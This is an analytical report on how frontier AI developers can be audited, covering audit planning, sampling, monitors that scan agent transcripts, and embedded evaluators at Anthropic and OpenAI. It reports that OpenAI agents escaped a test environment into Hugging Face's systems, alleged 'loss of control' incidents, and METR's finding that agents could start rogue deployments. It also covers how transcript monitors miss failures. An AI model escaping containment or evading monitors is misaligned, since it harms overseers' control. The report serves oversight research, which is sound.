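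The auditors begin by studying the company's aims, structure and published safety commitments. They then compile a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and rates each risk by its likelihood and impact. In the sample register of Gomez and colleagues, theft of model weights by a state scores 15, a dangerous-capability evaluation that misses a real capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. The register also has columns for whether each risk is growing and when someone last assessed it.

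A common way to produce such scores is to rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. This can hide the frontier AI risks that worry people most. A near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) both score 5, although few boards would treat them as equally urgent.

Auditors plan around residual risk, the risk that remains despite the company's controls. A dangerous function with excellent controls may need less attention than a moderately dangerous one with poor controls. But auditors learn how good the controls are mainly from earlier audits. If a company has never been audited, the first plan has to rely heavily on what managers report about themselves.

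The next step is to list every area that the auditors could examine, which internal auditors call the audit universe. It is their equivalent of a sampling frame. Gomez and colleagues build the list by tracing how each risk could lead to harm and noting where a control should prevent it. For the risk that outsiders use a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, they identify five areas:

- the evaluation that should reveal the model's hacking abilities;
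- the classifiers, which are filters that should block harmful outputs;
- the monitoring of how customers use the model;
- the response to incidents;
- the decision to release the model.

One area can guard against several risks, which is a reason to examine that area early. Incident response, for example, matters after both a theft of model weights and a cyberattack.

Finally, the auditors turn the list into a schedule, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The sample plan allots 100 days in the first quarter to auditing the evaluation of hacking abilities, 100 in the second to the classifiers and 80 in the third to incident response. It also lists the information the auditors will need for each audit. At that average, 12 audits a year would take about 1,120 working days, the work of roughly five full-time auditors.

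Gomez and colleagues give typical audit intervals of a year for high-risk areas, 12 to 24 months for moderate-risk areas and 24 to 36 months for low-risk ones. They credit these figures to the IIA, but also write that the IIA prescribes no fixed intervals because the right frequency depends on the organisation, its risks and its resources. The figures are therefore better read as common practice than as a professional rule.

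At the midpoints of these intervals, a company with four areas at each of the three risk levels would need about eight audits a year, compared with 12 if it audited every area annually.

The paper contrasts risk-based planning with cyclical auditing, in which auditors cover all areas on rotation, including those where little could go wrong. In a pure risk-based plan, an area gets an audit only when its residual risk is high enough compared with the others. An area that always ranks thirteenth in a plan with room for 12 audits will never get one. Gomez and colleagues allow that a cycle may inform the priorities in a risk-based plan. If auditors treat 36 months as a firm upper limit on the time between audits of low-risk areas, they will cover every area in rotation and audit the riskier ones more often.

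### Rotation compared with random draws

If auditors at the company with 12 functions in the earlier example can complete three deep audits each quarter, a fixed rotation covers every function within a year.

Now suppose that they draw three functions at random each quarter, without regard to earlier draws. A given function has a 9 in 12 chance of escaping each draw. The chance that it escapes all four in a year is

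(9/12)⁴ = 0.32

So a given function has a 32% chance of going unvisited all year. On average, the auditors miss nearly four of the 12 functions and visit some of the others more than once. The chance that a given function has had no visit is still 10% after two years and 3% after three.

The auditors could also mix the two methods. Each quarter, two of the three audits would follow the rotation, and the third would go to a function drawn at random from the remaining ten. The rotation would then take 18 months, so no function would wait longer than that, and an average of 2.6 functions would remain unvisited after a year. But any function not scheduled in a given quarter would have a one in ten chance of a visit, so its managers could not be sure of being left alone after an audit.

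### How long a defect goes undetected

How quickly auditors find a problem depends on more than coverage, because they may visit the right function and fail to recognise the defect. Suppose they visit a function at regular intervals of length T, and a defect appears at a random moment and persists until they find it. On average, it appears halfway between two visits, so their first chance to find it comes T/2 later.

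At each visit, the auditors recognise the defect with probability q. They then fail an average of 1/q − 1 times before they succeed, and each failure adds another full interval. The mean time for which the defect stays undetected is

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

With yearly visits and a recognition probability of one half, the mean delay is 12 × 1.5, or 18 months. The table lists it for other intervals.

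| Interval between visits | Every defect recognised (q = 1) | Half recognised (q = 0.5) | A quarter recognised (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 84 months |
| 36 months | 18 months | 54 months | 126 months |

A yearly audit with a 50% chance of recognizing a defect leaves defects in place for as long, on average, as a perfect audit every three years. An auditor choosing between more visits and more thorough ones should therefore compare how much each would shorten this delay. Doubling the number of visits halves it. Raising the chance of recognition in a yearly audit from 50% to 100% cuts it by two thirds, from 18 months to six.

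Some delays are also much longer than the average. With yearly visits and a q of one half, auditors miss one defect in eight on three successive visits, so those defects last more than two years.

Auditors can also use the formula to compare rotation with random draws. If they draw three of the 12 functions each quarter, a given function has a one-in-four chance of being audited. They therefore find a defect in it with probability q/4 each quarter, and the mean delay is 3(4/q − 1/2) months. When q is one half, this comes to 22.5 months, compared with 18 for a fixed rotation with the same number of audits. The difference is 4.5 months for any value of q.

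These results assume that each visit gives auditors a new chance to recognise the defect, which is not true if they repeat the same incomplete checklist. The formula also applies only to lasting defects, such as a broken monitoring tool. If staff skip one test before one launch, the lapse is over within days, and auditors who visit later can find it only if the records survive.

### How much more often to visit a risky function

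The same formula supports auditing some functions more often than others. The mean delay is proportional to the interval T, so the expected harm from a function's undetected defects is proportional to w × T, where w is the rate at which defects arise in the function multiplied by the harm each one does per month.

An auditor with a fixed number of visits minimizes total harm by visiting each function in proportion to the square root of its risk, assuming that all visits cost the same and are equally likely to reveal a defect. A function with four times the risk of another should get twice as many visits.

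In the opening example, the risky functions were six times as likely as the others to contain a defect. If the harm per defect is equal, the auditor should visit them about two and a half times as often, which is the square root of six. Intervals of 12, 24 and 36 months would suit areas whose risks are in the ratio 9 to 2.25 to 1. Every function stays on the schedule, because the square root of even a small risk is above zero, but the riskier ones are audited more often.

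### Shallow checks, deep audits and random visits

Auditors can combine these ideas in a three-part programme. Each year they make a shallow check of every function, examine a few in depth on rotation, and add deep audits of some functions drawn at random. The case for using such a programme at an AI developer rests on inference from older fields.

An auditor might spend a few days on a shallow check of a function. It could include asking what has changed in the function's staff, tools and policies, reading its list of incidents and exceptions, and checking whether its managers have fixed the problems found last time. A shallow check would reveal few hidden defects, but it could show that the function needs a deep audit sooner than planned. It would also help keep the list of functions up to date.

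Even a weak check can considerably shorten the delay in finding a defect. Suppose a deep audit reveals a given defect 80% of the time and each function gets one every three years. The mean delay is 27 months. Adding a shallow check that reveals the defect only 20% of the time in each of the two years between deep audits reduces the mean delay to about 20 months. Deep audits every year would cut it to nine months, but would require three times as many deep audits.

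Random visits let auditors check whether the functions rated as low-risk really have fewer defects. Without them, auditors would look hardest where they already expected problems, and the findings would tend to confirm their ratings.

### The ISO certification cycle

Organisations that certify management systems already use a mixture of this kind. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a company's policies and processes, not the safety of a particular model. The final draft of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Accreditors have begun to apply them, and NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) covers the requirements clause by clause for certifiers in India.

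ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general rules for certifying management systems, under which a certifier carries out an initial audit, two surveillance audits about a year apart, and then a recertification audit that restarts the cycle. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, sets the default rules for organisations with several sites. These defaults do not apply where a particular standard has its own rules, and ISO/IEC 42006 has a clause on sampling sites.

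Under the default rules in IAF (2023), a certifier may visit only a sample of sites if all the sites do very similar work, as bank branches do. The minimum sample for the initial audit is the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. For each surveillance audit, it is 0.6 times the square root. At recertification, it is the full square root, or 0.8 times that if the system has worked well over the cycle. The certifier must pick at least a quarter of the sample at random and chooses the rest so that the sites differ as much as possible, considering past findings, complaints and recent changes. Every year, the certifier also audits the central function that runs the system.

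For 1,700 local branches, the square-root rule gives a sample of 42, with at least 11 drawn at random. By the formula for clean samples, if those 11 were all clean, the certifier could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 24% of branches are defective. If all 42 were drawn at random and were clean, the limit would be about 7%. IAF describes the aim as adequate confidence from an audit that is also practical and affordable, and doesn't present the square root as a way to reach a given confidence level.

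The sample is only part of the evidence, because the organisation must include every site in its internal audits. ISO bars the certifier from doing those audits for a client. A serious failure at one sampled site blocks the certificate for every site until the organisation corrects it, and the organisation may not avoid this by dropping the site from the certificate. When an auditor finds a failure at one site, the organisation must investigate whether it affects others. The certifier must then take larger or more frequent samples until it is satisfied that the organisation has regained control.

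IAF excludes sites from sampling when they do different work, and an AI developer's functions are more like those sites than like bank branches. The certifier must visit every such site at the initial audit and at each recertification. In each of the two years between, it visits 30% of them, normally choosing different ones the second time. For a developer with 12 functions, an analogous rule would mean 12 audits at the start, four in each of the next two years, and 12 again at recertification. Treating the functions as similar would require only four audits at the start and three in each of the next two years, leaving eight functions unexamined at the start.

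Even under the stricter rule, four of the 12 functions go three years without a visit from the certifier. Small organisations cannot lengthen the cycle further. In a published answer, European Accreditation refused to let an organisation with a central office and two other sites alternate between those two sites indefinitely, because the formula requires visits to both at the initial audit and at recertification, but only one in each year between.

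### How the PCAOB selects audits to inspect

The PCAOB, which wrote the US sampling standard for financial auditors, also inspects those auditors' work. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, it annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three calendar years, with a few exceptions.

Within each firm, inspectors use both risk and random selection to choose which audits to review and which parts of them to examine. The firm has no say in the choice. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that most of the selected audits are ones in which the regulator sees a heightened risk of a material misstatement. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) lists some of the factors, including the audited company's industry, market value and any significant operations in emerging markets.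 Inspectors also focus on complex parts of an audit and on areas where they have repeatedly found deficiencies.

The share of faulty audits among those selected is therefore not an estimate of the share among all audits. The PCAOB warns readers not to take an inspection report as assurance about anything the report doesn't describe. James Doty, then the board's chairman, asked whether some randomisation would help it judge how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015).

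### TEMPER, a test of risk signals

Risk-directed selection depends on auditors being able to tell in advance where the defects are. TEMPER, a study of clinical trials, tested whether they can. In large trials, many hospitals and clinics treat the patients, and staff from the central trials unit visit some of these sites to check that they follow the protocol. To save effort, many units visit the sites where warning signs, known as triggers, have appeared in the data. TEMPER, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), examined whether these sites had more problems than others.

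Three cancer trials took part, each with more than 100 sites. The trials used 10 to 17 triggers, such as missing forms, slow answers to data queries, departures from the protocol and unusual rates of serious side effects. Staff could also add a "general concern", for instance after a worrying contact with a site. Every few months, each trial's team reviewed the scores and chose sites to visit, usually those with the most triggers.

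*Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* (Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer program that proposed a comparison site for each triggered site. The program looked for a site that had a similar number of patients and had been in the trial for about as long, but had a much lower trigger score. The mean score was 4.0 at the triggered sites and 0.8 at the comparison sites.

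Between 2013 and 2016, monitors visited 42 such pairs of sites. They planned the same checks at both sites and aimed to make the two visits within 28 days of each other. They graded a problem as critical if it could seriously affect patients or cast doubt on important data, and as major if it was less serious but still significant. A committee that didn't know which sites had been triggered reviewed every grade. The main measure was the share of visits that revealed at least one new major or critical problem.

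| Visits with at least one new problem | Triggered sites | Untriggered sites | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical, all kinds | 88% | 81% | 0.365 |
| Major or critical, leaving out re-consent | 86% | 60% | 0.007 |
| Major or critical, leaving out all consent problems | 69% | 45% | 0.027 |
| Critical, all kinds | 36% | 19% | 0.087 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if triggers made no difference. On the main measure, the gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Stenning and colleagues concluded that the triggers didn't separate the sites well enough.

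The result looks better for triggers if one leaves out problems with re-consent, which means asking patients to sign again when information about a treatment changes. These problems were common whether or not a site had been triggered. The review committee had recommended this second analysis before the first took place, so the researchers were not searching the data for a favourable result, but it was not the main test. Critical problems were about twice as common at triggered sites, though with only 42 pairs this difference might be due to chance.

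The figures suggest that risk signals have some value for finding less common problems but little for finding problems that occur almost everywhere. Auditors who visit only the sites with warnings can also miss serious problems. Even when re-consent problems are excluded, monitors found a major or critical problem at 60% of the sites they would not normally have visited at that time.

Only three of the individual triggers had even a modest link with what monitors found: slow answers to data queries, departures from the protocol and general concern. Two common triggers, missing forms and a large number of patients, had no clear value. An auditor of an AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that the biggest or busiest team must be the riskiest.

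The study's comparison has two weaknesses. Monitors knew which sites had been triggered and checked more consent forms there (a median of 44, compared with 35 at the other sites). This doesn't seem to explain the results, since the gap between the two groups was wider when consent problems were left out. The comparison sites were also chosen for their unusually low trigger scores. A random draw would have included some sites with warnings, so the advantage of triggered visits over random ones is probably smaller than the table shows.

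The percentages don't carry over to an AI developer, because clinical sites all follow one protocol while a developer's functions do different work. The design could still carry over, with the random visits in a mixed programme providing a comparison group. Auditors could then see whether functions with high risk scores had more serious defects. With four random visits a year, one company would need more than ten years to match TEMPER's 42, so auditors would have to pool results from several companies to get an answer sooner.

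### When AI changes faster than the audit cycle

AI practice may change too quickly for any of these cycles. Gomez and colleagues raise this problem themselves, citing estimates that the computing power used in training doubles about every six months and that major models appear roughly every 110 days. If a company released models at that rate, a defect in its testing process that lasted 18 months would affect about five of them.

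Like their models, companies change. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025. Growth like this can create teams that no earlier audit covered. Threats can also shift within a quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks carried out with its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. An audit plan approved that summer would have been based on the earlier kind of attack.

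Advocates of risk-directed audits reply that auditors can revise the plan without repeating the audits. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. Revising the plan takes far less work than an audit because it mainly occupies the head of internal audit. Gomez and colleagues regard a yearly plan with regular updates as the minimum for a frontier developer.

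They also suggest setting audit intervals by how quickly findings go out of date. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people discover new ways around its safeguards and the company replaces it. Access controls and logging systems change more slowly, and the rules on who may approve releases change least. A yearly audit may therefore be enough for release decisions, while tests of the model's safeguards may need repeating every quarter.

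With a fixed number of audits, auditing some functions more often means auditing others less often. Suppose auditors do 12 deep audits a year across 12 functions and move two functions to quarterly audits. Those two then use eight of the audits, leaving four for the other ten. If auditors recognise half of the defects present at each audit, the mean delay before a defect is recognised falls from 18 months to 4.5 for the two functions but rises to 45 for the other ten. The change reduces total harm only if the expected monthly harm from undetected defects is more than ten times as high in each of the two functions as in each of the others.

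Part of the work of an audit falls on the staff being audited, who have to give interviews, find documents and follow up on findings. Gomez and colleagues note that quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries. They recommend quarterly audits for the areas of highest risk, or for a period after a serious incident.

Audits triggered by events may use the available time better. Auditors would examine a function after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in a model's abilities or a release without the required approvals, rather than waiting for the next scheduled visit. Gomez and colleagues point to rapid reviews in other fields that take six to eight weeks, about half the time between major releases in the estimate they cite. Because they are short, such reviews give only limited assurance about a narrow question. Frequent rapid reviews would also take auditors away from the planned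 rotation, and could burden a team that is already dealing with an incident.

Event-triggered audits depend on the auditor hearing about the event. An incident log may record a breach, but it may not show that a team has quietly stopped following a procedure. In TEMPER, one of the few signals that helped at all was the general concern of staff in regular contact with the sites. An auditor who visits an AI developer once a year would have few chances to develop that kind of concern.

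## The case for continuous monitoring and embedded evaluators

Even a good audit plan leaves gaps of months or years between visits to the same function. Advocates of continuous scrutiny propose two ways to fill them. In continuous auditing, software checks records as the company creates them and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or longer, with nearly the same access as its staff, and can follow up on what they see and hear.

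The argument is strongest where systems change within days or a single failure could do great harm. A sample drawn in spring can't show that engineers switched off a filter in June. If a model breaks out of its test environment in one transcript out of a million, a sample small enough for people to read will almost certainly miss it, but software can scan every transcript.

### Conclusions that expire

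Like Gomez and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of checks by how fast each part of a company changes. They suggest deep assessments of governance, safety culture and security practices once or twice a year, and a separate review whenever there is a training run, a release or a serious incident. They also suggest automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, such as how the model responds to customers, the settings around it and the ways people use it.

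Continuous monitoring could catch configuration drift. Every day, software could compare the current model version, filters and instructions with those in the audit report, even if the full tests take months to repeat. An auditor would still have to work out whether any change was dangerous.

A simple model shows how quickly conclusions go out of date. Suppose material changes come at irregular moments, once every m days on average, and the auditor renews the conclusion every T days. The conclusion still describes the current system after t days with probability e^(−t/m). Averaged over the whole interval, the share of time for which it does so is

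(1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m)

| Time between checks | A material change every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% | 8% | 29% |
| Three months | 8% | 31% | 68% |
| One month | 23% | 63% | 88% |
| One day | 93% | 98% | over 99% |

The last column uses the interval Gomez and colleagues cite between major models. At that pace, a yearly audit's conclusions would apply to the current model less than a third of the time, even if the company never changed a safeguard between releases.

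Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define what counts as a material change. The company would warn the auditor of changes in advance, and a material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. A cruder option is to give every certificate an expiry date.

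Other industries have versions of this. Organisations with information security certificates must keep their controls working continuously, and aviation organisations must seek an amended approval if changes mean they no longer meet the requirements. Applying the idea to AI is harder because developers update their systems more often and a model's behaviour can shift gradually. There is also no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. With a low threshold, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, but with a high one, many small changes could add up to a very different system without triggering a review.

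In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. By the time the review appeared, 113 days after July 15, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, one in August or September and the other in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR had stated which models its conclusion covered, but a reader who applied it to Anthropic in November would have overlooked the two newer models.

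### Rare failures in long logs

Some of the worst failures are single events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests by two outside partners. California's attorney general has sued the company and alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

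Even 80 incidents would be hard to find by sampling. If the company had run ten million agent sessions over the period, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 2% chance of including any of the 80. With only one incident, the auditor would have needed to read 9.5 million sessions for a 95% chance of finding it.

Frequent checks can also be useful when each one is unlikely to find a defect. The formula for rotating audits gives the average time to find a lasting defect as T(1/q − 1/2), where T is the time between checks and q is the chance that each check finds it. A perfect yearly audit therefore takes an average of six months, while a daily automated check that detects the defect only 5% of the time takes an average of 19.5 days. But running the check more often doesn't help if the software wasn't set up to look for that kind of defect.

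If an event happens only once, the software has one chance to flag it in time. But if the company keeps its logs, auditors can search them again once they know what to look for. After the incidents of 2026, METR (2026) reviewed its own evaluations and reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### What software misses when it reads everything

Software that reads every transcript leaves no sampling risk, but it still misclassifies some. Its sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound transcripts it flags.

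Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The software flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Reading all the flags at five minutes each would take one person 105 eight-hour days. An auditor with less time has to rely on a sample again.

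A flagged transcript is still 89 times as likely to be bad as one drawn from the whole population. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad transcript, the auditor needs to read about 330 randomly chosen flagged transcripts, compared with about 29,500 random transcripts without the software. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 1,090 flags, of which 8% would be correct. But the usual way to reduce false alarms is to flag only the most suspicious transcripts, which tends to lower sensitivity too.

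The auditor also needs evidence for the 90% detection rate and the 1% false-alarm rate, and this has to come from transcripts checked by hand. The false-alarm rate is easy to estimate. If the auditor reads 300 of the 10,089 flags at random and only two or three are real, nearly all the flags must be false, so the rate is close to 1%.

Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because the bad transcripts the software missed are scattered among the 989,911 it didn't flag. If there are ten, the auditor would have to read about 256,000 unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor reads 2,995 at random and all are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged transcripts are bad. But 0.1% of them is 990 transcripts, and if the software had caught 90 bad transcripts and missed 990, its sensitivity would be only 8%.

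Auditors can find more missed cases with the same amount of reading by concentrating on transcripts that monitoring software almost flagged. Such software often gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose eight of the ten missed transcripts are among the 50,000 with scores just below it. Reading 10,000 of those at random would have an 83% chance of exposing at least one missed case, compared with 10% for 10,000 drawn from all the unflagged transcripts. The auditor should still read some low-scoring transcripts, since they may include failures that the software can't detect at all.

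Auditors can also test the software the way they can test human reviewers, by planting transcripts known to be bad. If the software flags 90 out of 100, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. It could be far lower for failures that nobody thought to plant.

A second monitor with a different design offers a further check on the first monitor's sensitivity. If the second monitor finds 80 real cases and the first also flagged 72 of them, the first monitor's estimated sensitivity is 90%. This estimate will be too high if the two monitors tend to miss the same cases, as they might if both rely on the same AI model.

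Outside evaluators have begun to test developers' monitors. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, looking for weaknesses as an attacker would.

### From short tests to desks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually worked with much less access than employees. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through its API, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b had stricter terms. METR (2025) disclosed that the scope was intentionally narrow and that OpenAI had to approve the post.

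METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, says the companies allowed more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, running outside the company's control, but could not make these hard to shut down. The assessment was still periodic, and METR expected this main finding to change substantially within months, before the repeat it tentatively planned for late 2026.

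That summer, OpenAI piloted an embedded evaluation of its monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

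Anthropic offered more in October. It has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six members, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

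Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what was removed. News reports differ on what METR may see. According to NDTV, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News describes these as categories that Anthropic may ask METR to remove from publications. The difference matters because an evaluator who has seen the evidence can at least judge whether it supports the published conclusion.

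METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. NDTV cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

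METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research suggests what such access makes possible. METR had access to internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The project is separate from the embedded programme and began before it. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A published figure for an earlier Anthropic model was 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, which an outsider could not have tested.

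The length of the assessment mattered too. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months changed several times during the 11 weeks, and METR had little confidence in its final view. An evaluator who visited for a week would have seen only one stage of that process.

However, readers of the public report cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details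 were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length. The terms concern alignment, here meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and the safeguards for models during training and internal use.

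| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and saved intermediate versions, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment is under discussion | Samples of intermediate versions, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Not among the terms quoted |
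| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Ongoing collaboration | Model internals, through Goodfire's own tools | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

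In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR works with the company directly and can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but its access consists partly of samples.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

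Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) argue that the agreements fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

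OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Apollo can also suggest people for the list, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

These terms affect what an evaluator can conclude about the company as a whole. An evaluator who can follow a lead from one team to another may discover things that no sampling plan would have included. If the company must approve the models, the period and the people, the evaluator sees more deeply into a part of the company that the company itself helped to choose.

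### Can anyone afford it?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that continuous access costs several million dollars a year. They think automation could reduce that cost and that the initial investment would pay for itself over many audits. But they expect that auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel out the savings.

Automated review makes reading logs much cheaper. Suppose software reads a transcript for one cent, while a person takes five minutes and costs $60 an hour. Having people read the million transcripts in the earlier example would cost $5 million. Having software read them would cost $10,000, and having people check all 10,089 flags would add about $50,000. The more expensive part of continuous auditing may be the work that is hard to automate, such as interviews, investigations and tests of the monitors.

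Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and calls whatever they don't reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Anthropic has compared its scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

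Krell's point holds if the aim is to read everything. Six people reading full time, at five minutes a transcript for 220 eight-hour days a year, would finish about 127,000 transcripts a year and need almost eight years to read a million. Software and a narrower question make the task more manageable. METR spent 11 weeks on the pace of Anthropic's research, which shows that a small team can study one subject in depth. Krell proposes that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialist evaluators team up with large professional services firms, since few organisations have all the necessary skills.

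### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. METR does not accept payment for this work, but the companies have given it free access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the result may still feel that future work or continued access does. This pressure could be stronger for an embedded evaluator, whose whole method depends on access. Close contact with staff may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them.

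Financial regulators limit such pressure by restricting how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues note that this would be difficult in frontier AI because there are few companies to audit. They propose public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, at the higher assurance levels, payment by someone other than the audited company.

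Goodfire's position shows how the roles can blur. Thezvi compares its work to contracting for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

METR's reports of November 5 are some evidence that an evaluator with access to a company can still publish findings the company would not welcome. METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had removed. Both were inconvenient for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. This is only one case, though, and if an evaluator softened its findings to keep its access, the public would not see that it had.

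### Confidentiality and unsettled methods

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and METR now works with several of these companies. Attackers have also targeted METR. In March 2026, they stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

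Brundage and colleagues recommend monitored company devices, on-site work, and isolated rooms or computer systems for the most sensitive material. Companies could also divide an audit among several organisations so that none sees everything. That would limit the damage from a leak but make it harder for any one evaluator to connect a problem in training with a decision about release.

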